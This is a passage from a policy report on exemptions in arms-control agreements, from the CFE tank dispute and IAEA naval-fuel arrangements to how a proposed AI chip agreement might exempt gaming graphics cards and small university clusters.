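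The naval and coastal tanks add up to 933. The Soviet Union also promised to count them within its total of 13,150 tanks in the treaty area, according to the text published by FAS. They took up about 7 per cent of that total, which left fewer tanks for the army.

The Soviet Union did not have to admit that it had misread the treaty. According to the American analysis in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, no settlement was possible if either side had to formally give up its interpretation of Article III. The Soviet Union therefore made its promises outside the treaty, which left the legal question open but gave the other countries nearly everything they wanted in practice. In July, Hogg told Parliament that the Soviet Union would comply with the limits in practice and that the signatories could go ahead with ratification (Hansard, 1991).

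A second gap was that the treaty did not cover land east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had stockpiled large amounts of equipment. Hogg had told Parliament in March that this was legal but worrying. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), also of 14 June, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995, but it kept the right to store other equipment there. An agreement on chips would have the same problem if some countries stayed outside it.

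### Uranium for submarines

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this by tracking their nuclear material. Submarine reactors make this difficult because their fuel is nuclear material in military use, and navies do not want inspectors to see how a reactor works or where a submarine goes.

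Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for a military use other than weapons. The country must promise not to use the material in a nuclear explosive, tell the IAEA how much is involved and make an arrangement with the agency. Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use.

No country is known to have diverted material to weapons by this route. The clause has been in the model agreement since the early 1970s, but it attracted little attention until countries without nuclear weapons came close to having nuclear submarines.

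Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. In 2023, Australia formally asked to begin negotiating the arrangement. The IAEA (2023) said the matter was legally serious and technically complex, and that the result would go to its Board of Governors "for appropriate action".

The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna says the risk is low. Australia will receive the fuel in complete, welded power units and will not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it. Using the fuel in a weapon would require further chemical processing, in plants that Australia does not have and says it will not seek. The three partners have also agreed not to transfer any material until the arrangement with the IAEA is in place.

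Critics point to the kind and amount of fuel. A document that the IAEA circulated among its members puts the amount at four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosives at 25 kilograms each. By contrast, it says, some countries are developing their own submarines to run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. China has pressed for all IAEA members to discuss the matter, most recently in the Permanent Mission of China's *Chair's Summary* (2025) of a workshop it held that April. The UK government (2025) replied for the partners that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval reactors.

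The British reply is right about the text, but it does not show how good the checks will be. The amount of uranium alone also does not show that Australia could divert it. To divert it, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open a sealed reactor and build a secret plant to process the fuel.

Brazil raises a different problem because it is developing its own submarine and makes its own fuel, so inspectors would have to follow the uranium through more plants before it reached the reactor. Its inspection agreement provides for "special procedures" for such fuel, which suggests that checks would be adapted rather than dropped. The IAEA (2024) reports that it has visited Brazilian facilities and proposed measures to protect sensitive information while still giving assurance that nobody diverts the material.

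Both sets of talks were still going on when IDN-InDepthNews reviewed them in late 2025. President Trump had already announced, on 29 October, that South Korea would build nuclear submarines at a shipyard in Philadelphia. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine*, Rauf (2026) argues that the three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the inspection system. He worries partly that, even if Australia never misuses the clause, a later country could cite the Australian arrangement as a precedent and use its own submarine programme to keep uranium away from inspectors.

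### Why some gaps closed faster than others

The cases where a party used a disputed exemption differ in their causes and in how long a response took:

| Case | Main cause | Time to a response | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft carriers | Design to the threshold | 5 months from the start of construction | Yes, with a new definition |
| Small warships | Design to the threshold | More than 4 years from the start of construction | Not for Japan, which had left |
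| Krasnoyarsk radar | Relabelling by purpose | 6 years from detection | Yes for this radar; wording unchanged |
| Naval and coastal tanks | Relabelling by owner | 7 months from signature | Yes in practice; wording unchanged |
| Aerosolised drugs | Relabelling by purpose | 19 years from the theatre siege | Only for countries that accept the decision |

When a country designs a weapon to fit a threshold, the other parties can usually agree on the facts. Everyone could see that Ryujo was an aircraft carrier, and the remedy was to change a number or a definition. Relabelling an item causes longer arguments because the parties disagree about what it is. The Soviet tanks were a partial exception, since both sides knew what they were and disagreed only about who had to count them.

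The speed of the response also depended on what else the governments were negotiating. The two fastest settlements came when Japan was already at a naval conference and when the Soviet Union needed other countries to ratify the CFE Treaty. The United States had some leverage over Krasnoyarsk because the Soviet Union wanted START. Russia was already a full member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2002, and its critics had much less to offer or withhold. This is only a rough pattern from a few cases, but it suggests settling doubtful exemptions before an agreement enters into force.

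Technical change after signing explains only part of how these exemptions became loopholes. Opioids strong enough to knock people out existed well before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993, and the drafters of the naval treaties knew about small carriers and torpedoes. Technology mainly affected how well an evasion worked. Japan's designers could fit a destroyer's weapons onto a very small hull, but this made the ship prone to capsizing. Chip designers also adjust products to fit export thresholds, with the milder drawback that the chips are slower.

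### Exemptions that caused little trouble

Famous loopholes are a poor guide to how often exemptions fail, because disputes produce accusations, speeches and legal papers, while an exemption that works leaves little more than entries in a database. The space-launch allowance in START I seems to be an example of an exemption that worked and left little record.

The naval treaties also contained exemptions that were difficult to exploit. The London treaty left certain minelayers, supply ships and other special vessels out of the tonnage limits, but it listed them by name, so countries could not design new warships to fit the exemption. Another ship built for the same purpose counted toward the limits unless it met the ordinary exemption for small or lightly armed vessels. Japan could replace two old minelayers, but only with ships of at most 5,000 tons and 20 knots.

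The law-enforcement exception did not undo the wider ban on chemical weapons either. By the time of the 2021 vote, countries had destroyed more than 98 per cent of their declared stockpiles under OPCW verification. The convention was mainly about these large arsenals, though their destruction does not rule out secret programmes.

Other exemptions worked only while the treaty was in force. The London treaty let Japan keep the battleship Hiei for training if it removed much of the ship's armour, at least one of its four main turrets and enough boilers to limit it to 18 knots. Japan did so, but in the late 1930s, after the naval limits had collapsed, it rebuilt Hiei as a fully armed battleship.

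## Could gaming graphics cards be exempted?

Hundreds of millions of people own a gaming graphics card, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government that counted every gaming card would have to track each one through second-hand sales, repairs and house moves, though the owners mostly want to play games.

A single card is also of little use for training a frontier model. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia released in January 2025 as its top gaming card, performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the kind of arithmetic that training normally uses. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow, would take about 151 years. Even a run of 10^22 FLOP, which the draft does not restrict, would take a year and a half.

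In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), American chipmakers asked the US government to exclude chips that are "not susceptible of effective control because of the way they are sold", meaning products that shops sell from stock to anyone and that buyers install themselves. The association also doubted that anyone could track chips electronically, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year. That figure exaggerates the difficulty because it includes the simple chips in cars and household appliances, but gaming cards alone would still be a very large number to track.

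Most gaming cards are much slower than an RTX 5090, and exempting them would carry little risk. The difficult cases are the few fastest models, especially when one owner has many of them.

### How a gaming card compares with an AI chip

The table compares the RTX 5090 with the H100 and the B200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The figures are Nvidia's, except for TPP, which is calculated from them.

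| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 210 or 419 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| TPP | 6,704 | 15,824 | 36,000 |

The RTX 5090 gaming card has two operation rates because it can keep running totals at two levels of precision. Training usually uses 32-bit totals to keep rounding errors from building up, and the card then performs 210 trillion operations a second. It reaches 419 trillion only with less precise 16-bit totals. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the TPP rules use whichever rate gives the highest result, so the card's TPP is 419 × 16, or about 6,704.

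Scher has argued that an H100 is probably less than ten times as fast as a top gaming card. These figures support that, since the H100 is 4.7 times as fast in training arithmetic and has 2.4 times the TPP. The B200 is nearly 11 times as fast as the gaming card in training arithmetic.

The RTX 5090 has more than half the H100's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its own memory), even though it uses ordinary graphics memory. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor.

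The gaming card is weakest at working with other chips. The H100 and B200 have NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, but the RTX 5090 has to exchange data through the computer's standard expansion slot, at a seventh of the H100's rate. Its small memory makes this worse. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 16 bits each, so storing it would take at least seven cards, and training it needs several times as much memory.

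Large groups of gaming cards would still come under the draft agreement if its technical annex treated them as AI chips. Forty RTX 5090s have 1,280 GB of memory, the same as the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, so 41 would exceed it. At the card's launch price of $1,999, 41 cost about $82,000. A large gaming café or an animation studio could own that many, and would then have to move them to a monitored facility.

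### How US export rules treat gaming cards

The United States has tried to keep AI chips out of China without stopping sales of gaming cards. Its first rule, issued in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of 5,285 but no link that fast, so the rule did not cover it.

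The condition on links was easy to get around. Nvidia made versions of its data-centre chips with slower links and sold them in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such chips could be nearly as good for training. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition, which had also kept the RTX 4090 outside the rule.

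The Bureau also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying larger numbers of weaker data-centre chips. CSET explains that simply lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming chips. The Bureau therefore added two criteria. One was performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres and roughly indicates how modern a chip is. The other was whether the maker had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres.

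The result for exports to China was as follows:

| Type of chip | TPP and density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data-centre | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice 25 days ahead |
| Other, including gaming | TPP of 4,800 or more | Notice 25 days ahead |
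| Other, including gaming | TPP below 4,800 | None under this rule |

The RTX 4090 fell in the third row because its TPP was about 10 per cent above the limit. Nvidia (2023) named it alongside the A100 and H100 in a filing to investors on 17 October. On 23 October, the government told the company that the controls applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) does not include the RTX 4090 among the products it names.

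Giving notice was a lighter requirement than getting a full licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could still refuse the export within the 25 days. The Bureau said in its press release that the aim was to see where "a small number of high-end gaming chips" were going and to prevent misuse.

The rule was much looser outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes. CSET read it as allowing an exporter to send an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain without a licence or notice. A Chinese company that wanted gaming cards for AI could therefore have bought them openly through a foreign branch. An application to send an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably have failed. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put exports that needed no notice under a separate licence exception.

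The next major rule, issued in January 2025, required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" and reached consumer products, including chips used for gaming and education. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, according to the law firm Covington, but it kept the controls on China.

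### Chips designed to fit the rules

After each rule, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just inside the new limits. Fortune (2023) described the first of them as a way to circumvent the controls, while CSET pointed out that they were legal. The main ones were:

| Date | Chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | A800 | Link from 600 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
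| March 2023 | H800 | Link from 900 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| December 2023 | RTX 4090 D (gaming) | TPP from 5,285 to about 4,707 | 4,800 |
| Early 2024 | H20 | TPP from 15,824 to 2,368 | 2,400 |
| January 2025 | RTX 5090 D (gaming) | TPP from 6,704 to 4,750 | 4,800 |
| August 2025 | RTX 5090 D V2 (gaming) | Memory from 32 to 24 GB; memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s | Reportedly 1,400 GB/s |

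Japan's torpedo boats were about 11 per cent under the naval treaty's threshold of 600 tons. Nvidia was able to get its gaming cards within 1 or 2 per cent of their own threshold because a chipmaker can adjust a finished design by switching off parts of it.

The RTX 5090 D is the most encouraging case for an exemption. Nvidia kept all 21,760 graphics cores and reduced only the card's speed at AI arithmetic, by 29 per cent, so it plays games about as well as the original RTX 5090. A limit on TPP can therefore work with little effect on gaming, provided owners can't undo the restriction.

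The H20 was less reassuring. Its TPP was 85 per cent below the H100's and its density was about 2.9, both low enough for export without a licence. But Nvidia kept the fast link and gave it 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which made it good at running finished models. The government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. In August, Nvidia and its main competitor, AMD, reportedly agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*.

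In January 2026 the government set new limits that fitted existing chips. It offered case-by-case review of licences for China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 0.5 per cent under the limit. The old TPP limit of 4,800, which had restricted the RTX 4090, was less than a quarter as high.

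The January rule also works partly as a separate allowance. For each type of chip, an exporter may send China no more than half the computing power it has shipped to customers in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that this would allow exports to China equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. The estimate assumes that American customers bought 85 per cent of the chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, opposes the policy.

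The most recent rules focus more on who uses the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued interim rules to stop certain foreign users from accessing advanced American computing (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Later that month, data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia reportedly needed export licences to receive Nvidia's AI chips (Morales 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). A limit on chip speed does not stop customers from renting the chip over the internet from another country.

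### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

A top gaming card is awkward to put in a server because its large cooler usually makes it thicker than a server card, and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. Workshops in China have replaced the coolers on RTX 4090s with slim ones that push the air out of the back, so that several cards fit side by side. Some have also rebuilt the card with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount.

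Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, investigated the trade in restricted GPUs in China for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Its reporters met middlemen, users, and independent repair shops that salvage components from dead circuit boards and modify banned GPUs by hand. The investigation is good evidence that the skills and demand exist but poor evidence of scale, because workshop visits and sellers' advertisements can't show how many rebuilt cards are running in servers. A new cooler or extra memory also doesn't give a card the fast link it lacks.

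Nvidia itself tries to keep gaming cards out of data centres. Since late 2017, the licence for its gaming drivers (the software that lets a computer use the cards) has forbidden data-centre use except for blockchain processing. The company has a commercial reason, since its data-centre chips cost many times as much as gaming cards.

The licence would be a weak safeguard for an arms agreement. Only Nvidia can enforce it, the term "data centre" is open to argument, and a company already evading export controls has little reason to fear a breach of contract. Nvidia needed such a clause, which also suggests that the hardware alone did not keep customers from using gaming cards in place of more expensive chips.

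### A tariff that exempts chips by use

The export rules classify a chip mainly by its specifications and how its maker sells it. The United States has also exempted chips based on how the buyer uses them. On 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, effective the next day.

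The tariff first selects chips by specification. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it applies within two narrow ranges:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200 but slower memory, so the tariff doesn't apply to it.

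The importer of a covered chip can then claim an exemption if the chip is for one of these uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- start-ups
- consumer products outside data centres, such as gaming computers, workstations and cars
- industrial equipment outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add others. Almost every American buyer qualifies, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. They have to stop there because the export rule requires an independent American laboratory to test them before they leave. CNAS suggests this arrangement may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Shilov (2026), in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, reported on 3 December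 that Representative Gregory Meeks had accused the government and Nvidia of violating that ban.

The tariff's exemption for gaming has almost no practical effect, because people don't buy H200s to play games. The tariff also exempts data centres, although the export rules are strictest for data-centre chips. A chip agreement could not copy these categories, because frontier training takes place in large data centres.

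If chips are exempted by use, makers can't get around the rule by redesigning the chip. But the use can change after the importer has filled in the form. A false claim under the tariff costs the government a quarter of the chip's price, while a false claim under an AI agreement could hide a training cluster.

CNAS describes the same problem with the export licences, which require exporters to certify that no banned user will get access to the chips. It considers these certifications almost impossible to enforce, because chips can easily move between companies once they are in China, and a buyer can be a front. It cites Huawei, which probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million Taiwanese-made chips that it could not buy itself. This assessment seems right for a seller who has to rely on the customer's word, but an agreement with inspections would have better means of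 checking.

### Three tests for a gaming card

Drafters could define an exempt card by its marketing, performance or physical features. The table applies one version of each test to five Nvidia chips. The L40S is a data-centre chip that uses the same processor design as the RTX 4090. It has ordinary graphics memory and no NVLink.

| Chip | Marketed for gaming | TPP below 4,800 | No HBM and no fast link |
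|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Exempt | Counted | Exempt |
| RTX 5090 D | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| L40S | Counted | Counted | Exempt |
| H20 | Counted | Exempt | Counted |
| H100 | Counted | Counted | Counted |

The marketing test gives the answers most people would expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses it as part of its rule, and the chip industry wants a similar exemption for anything sold freely in shops. The Bureau considers a chip's features as well as its advertising, so a maker can't exempt an H100 just by labelling it a gaming chip. But much can still depend on the label. The RTX 4090 and the L40S differ by only about 11 per cent in total processing performance, yet exporting the first to China required 25 days' notice, while exporting the second required a full licence. The label also doesn't prevent a buyer from putting a gaming card in a server.

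The Semiconductor Industry Association's proposed definition of a data centre has a similar gap. It covers facilities that provide "shared access to applications and data" through a complex infrastructure, so a company that trained its own models on a private cluster could argue that the cluster was not a data centre. If retail products were exempt, a buyer could also collect thousands of cards from ordinary shops.

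A performance ceiling is easier to check, because a laboratory can measure performance on a sample. The Bureau combines a ceiling with its marketing test, and Scher and colleagues rely on the combined speed and memory of a cluster. The main problem is that gaming cards keep getting faster, so a fixed ceiling would gradually catch cheaper and more common models. TPP rose by 27 per cent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. Raising the ceiling with each new generation would avoid this but would also exempt better AI hardware. A TPP ceiling alone also misses chips such as the H20, whose strengths are its memory and its links to other chips.

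Physical features are harder to relabel. The Bureau already uses them as a warning sign for chip factories. The factories have to look more closely at an order from certain customers if the product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The RTX 5090 has about 92 billion transistors, so it falls outside that description only because it uses ordinary memory. A repair shop can swap ordinary memory chips, but it could hardly add HBM, which the manufacturer builds into the same package as the processor.

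The features that separate gaming cards from AI chips have changed over time, though. AMD sold a gaming card with HBM, the Radeon VII, in 2019, and Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 had an NVLink connector. Ordinary graphics memory has also improved, and the RTX 5090 now has more memory bandwidth than the first A100, a data-centre chip with HBM. If an agreement exempted every chip without HBM or a fast link, makers would have a strong incentive to improve the data-centre chips they already make without these features, such as Nvidia's L40S.

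Combining the performance and feature tests would count the H20 and the L40S, but also the RTX 5090, which is a real gaming card. Raising the ceiling to 7,000 to exempt the RTX 5090 would also exempt the L40S, a slower data-centre chip. Drafters would have to accept some data-centre chips in the exempt group, fall back on the marketing label, or limit gamers to cards like the RTX 5090 D. The third choice seems the least burdensome, since games hardly use the AI speed that card gives up.

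None of the three tests limits how many exempt cards one owner can put in a building. An aggregation rule, which counts exempt items once their total passes a limit, would do so without affecting people who own one or two cards. The draft's 16-H100 threshold already works this way, but gaming cafés and studios would need a higher limit or the option to file a simple declaration instead of moving their cards to a monitored site. A limit for each building would not stop owners from linking cards in many homes over the internet.

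## Could university and other small clusters be exempted?

An agreement could exempt a university's cluster because it is small or because a university owns it. A size limit applies to all owners equally, and inspectors can check it by counting chips. An exemption for universities or for research could cover a much larger cluster, but inspectors would have to find out who was using it and for what.

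### Why the draft agreement stops at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly to spare private owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. They write that nobody would exceed the threshold by accident by keeping a few old games consoles. The limit of 25 gigabits a second on links between machines serves the same purpose, because home internet connections are slower than that.

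The threshold also had to suit the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. They also assume 50 per cent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed in practice:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = about 15,800 trillion operations a second

This equals the full 16-bit rate of 16 H100s, so the times are the same. A run would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which it needs approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. It would take 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of older models.

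The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so an owner can't lower the total by using lower-precision numbers. Using assumptions they call realistic but optimistic, Scher and colleagues conclude that people could reach the lowest threshold on undeclared chips, but that reaching the highest would be somewhat impractical.

They don't discuss the limit for older models in this context, and the numbers for that limit are less reassuring. Someone could download an existing open model and use unmonitored chips to exceed the draft's limit on additional training in about ten weeks. The draft forbids using exempt chips this way, but the size of the exemption does little to prevent it.

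Newer chips could also shorten the calculated training time. Seven of Nvidia's B200s have a combined TPP of 252,000 and 1,260 GB of memory, just under the draft's limits of 253,184 and 1,280 GB. B200s can compute with 4-bit numbers at twice their 8-bit rate. If 4-bit training worked well enough, seven of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year instead of two. However, a standard B200 server holds eight chips, so a laboratory that bought even one server would have to declare it.

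### Small sites are hard to find

A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They set their threshold at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, although they accept that it may have to fall to eight.

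Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at declared sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden sites. They argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first. Inspectors can monitor declared chips however few there are, and can track new chips because only a handful of factories make them. But they can find a hidden site only if it produces detectable signs, and smaller sites produce weaker ones.

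The table shows how those signs fade. The last row extends their figure of about one kilowatt for each H100, including cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
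| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | About 16 kilowatts | Probably nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. In a test they cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, the smallest of which was labelled a small university cluster. Electricity records don't help much either, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States.

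The estimate of 10 megawatts comes from a single public analysis with very few small sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

The draft's threshold is therefore about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find. To find clusters between those two sizes, an agreement would depend on declarations, sales records and whistleblowers. Universities pose less of a problem here than owners who want to stay hidden, because they often publish detailed descriptions of their clusters. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and lowering the threshold in stages as inspectors gain experience,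 but they warn that this would give governments more time to hide chips.

### How large research clusters are

Most academic AI researchers use very few chips at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at once and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Even if all four were H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take eight years.

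Researchers usually share a cluster, though, and the draft counts the whole cluster. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a modest research cluster of the same name, which had 88 V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and was due to add 36 A100s and four H100s in late 2024. By Nvidia's ratings, all these chips add up to about 26 H100-equivalents. The V100s alone came to only about 11 H100-equivalents, but they had at least 16 GB of memory each, or at least 1,408 GB in total, so Hyperion passed the draft's memory limit with chips it bought in 2019.

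*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a larger academic cluster, with 880 GPUs from several generations. Its 24 H100s alone would exceed the threshold. National machines are far bigger. Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000.

Other proposals would exempt larger clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require licences above 10^17 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would require them above 10^18 FLOP/s. These thresholds are roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits.

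| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Exempt at 16? | Exempt at 100? | Exempt at 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's four GPUs | 4 at most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperion | About 26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Academic cluster with 880 GPUs | Probably several hundred | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | No | No | No |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | No | No | No |

The 16-chip threshold would exempt a professor with one or two older servers but hardly any shared university cluster with modern GPUs. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. That may be broader than their own definition, which covers only AI chips and hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identifies 87 academic clusters, only 15 of which consist purely of GPU systems.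 A cluster with only ordinary processors might stay exempt, depending on how the technical annex defined an AI chip.

The burden would also fall unevenly. In 2024, four Australian institutions held about 74 per cent of the GPU capacity that *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counted across the country's research institutions. A size limit would affect those four most and might not affect institutions with only a few chips.

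A university could still use its cluster without the exemption. Under the draft, large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger monitored site and use them remotely. Researchers could still do training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, as long as they followed the draft's separate restrictions on AI research.

The paperwork could still be a nuisance. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip in a covered cluster and wait for approval. This rule could affect Paderborn University and Fulda University of Applied Sciences, which use retired research machines for teaching. Under the draft, countries should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers. That would split up many research clusters, which combine GPUs with thousands of ordinary processor cores. Scher and colleagues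 concede that this separation isn't strictly necessary, and dropping it for universities seems reasonable.

### Exemptions for research in current law

An exemption for research could cover the larger clusters, and some AI laws already have one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

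New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's similar law has no exemption for universities.

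The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, without limiting the exemption to academic research.

These exemptions barely weaken the two laws, which are aimed mainly at powerful products from large companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. But the draft agreement bans training runs a hundred times smaller than those New York regulates. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, Isambard-AI could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, and JUPITER in half a day. A blanket exemption for universities would therefore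 exempt some of the machines most capable of carrying out banned training runs.

The draft has no exemption for universities, so a large research cluster would depend on the technical body's power to exempt particular activities, such as medical technology. The body could allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP and presume approval for smaller runs that would otherwise need a full review. Its head could also exempt other activities he or she considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision.

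### A company laboratory inside a university

Suppose a company pays for a laboratory in a university building. It supplies 64 H100s, its engineers work there with professors, and it plans to sell the model they train. The laboratory could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about six months. The table shows how the wording of each exemption applies to this case. It omits the two laws' other thresholds, which such a small laboratory would not reach.

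| Exemption | What decides the matter | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's 16-chip threshold | Size | Not exempt |
| EU AI Act | Purpose and stage of development | Exempt until the company puts the model on the market or into service |
| RAISE Act | Owner and purpose | University's academic research exempt; company's own work not exempt |
| Draft's exemptions for activities | Approval of a specific project | Exempt from some training rules if approved; chips still monitored |

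The European exemption would end too late for a chip agreement. The AI Act regulates what companies release, so it can exempt development. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, and the training would be over by the time a company sold its model.

New York's wording at least separates the university from the company. But in a shared laboratory, the same person may both teach and work on the company's product. The company could also donate the chips to the university and have professors lead the project on paper. The Soviet Union tried something similar when it handed the Krasnoyarsk radar to its Academy of Sciences, which did not change what the radar could do.

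University records could help inspectors, but they vary a lot. Twelve of the German academic clusters normally require a peer-reviewed proposal for access, so they would have documents showing what each project was for. Nine others grant access after a simple request, and ten are reserved for particular research groups.

Approving specific projects seems the best of these approaches for a large machine, because the laboratory would have to describe its work before starting and the chips would stay under supervision. But it leaves a lot to the technical body's judgment. "Medical technology" could cover a small program that reads X-rays or a very capable general model that also answers medical questions. The draft also sets no upper limit on the size of an approved run. A fixed limit for each kind of project would reduce the damage from a bad decision.

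### Small quantities of nuclear material

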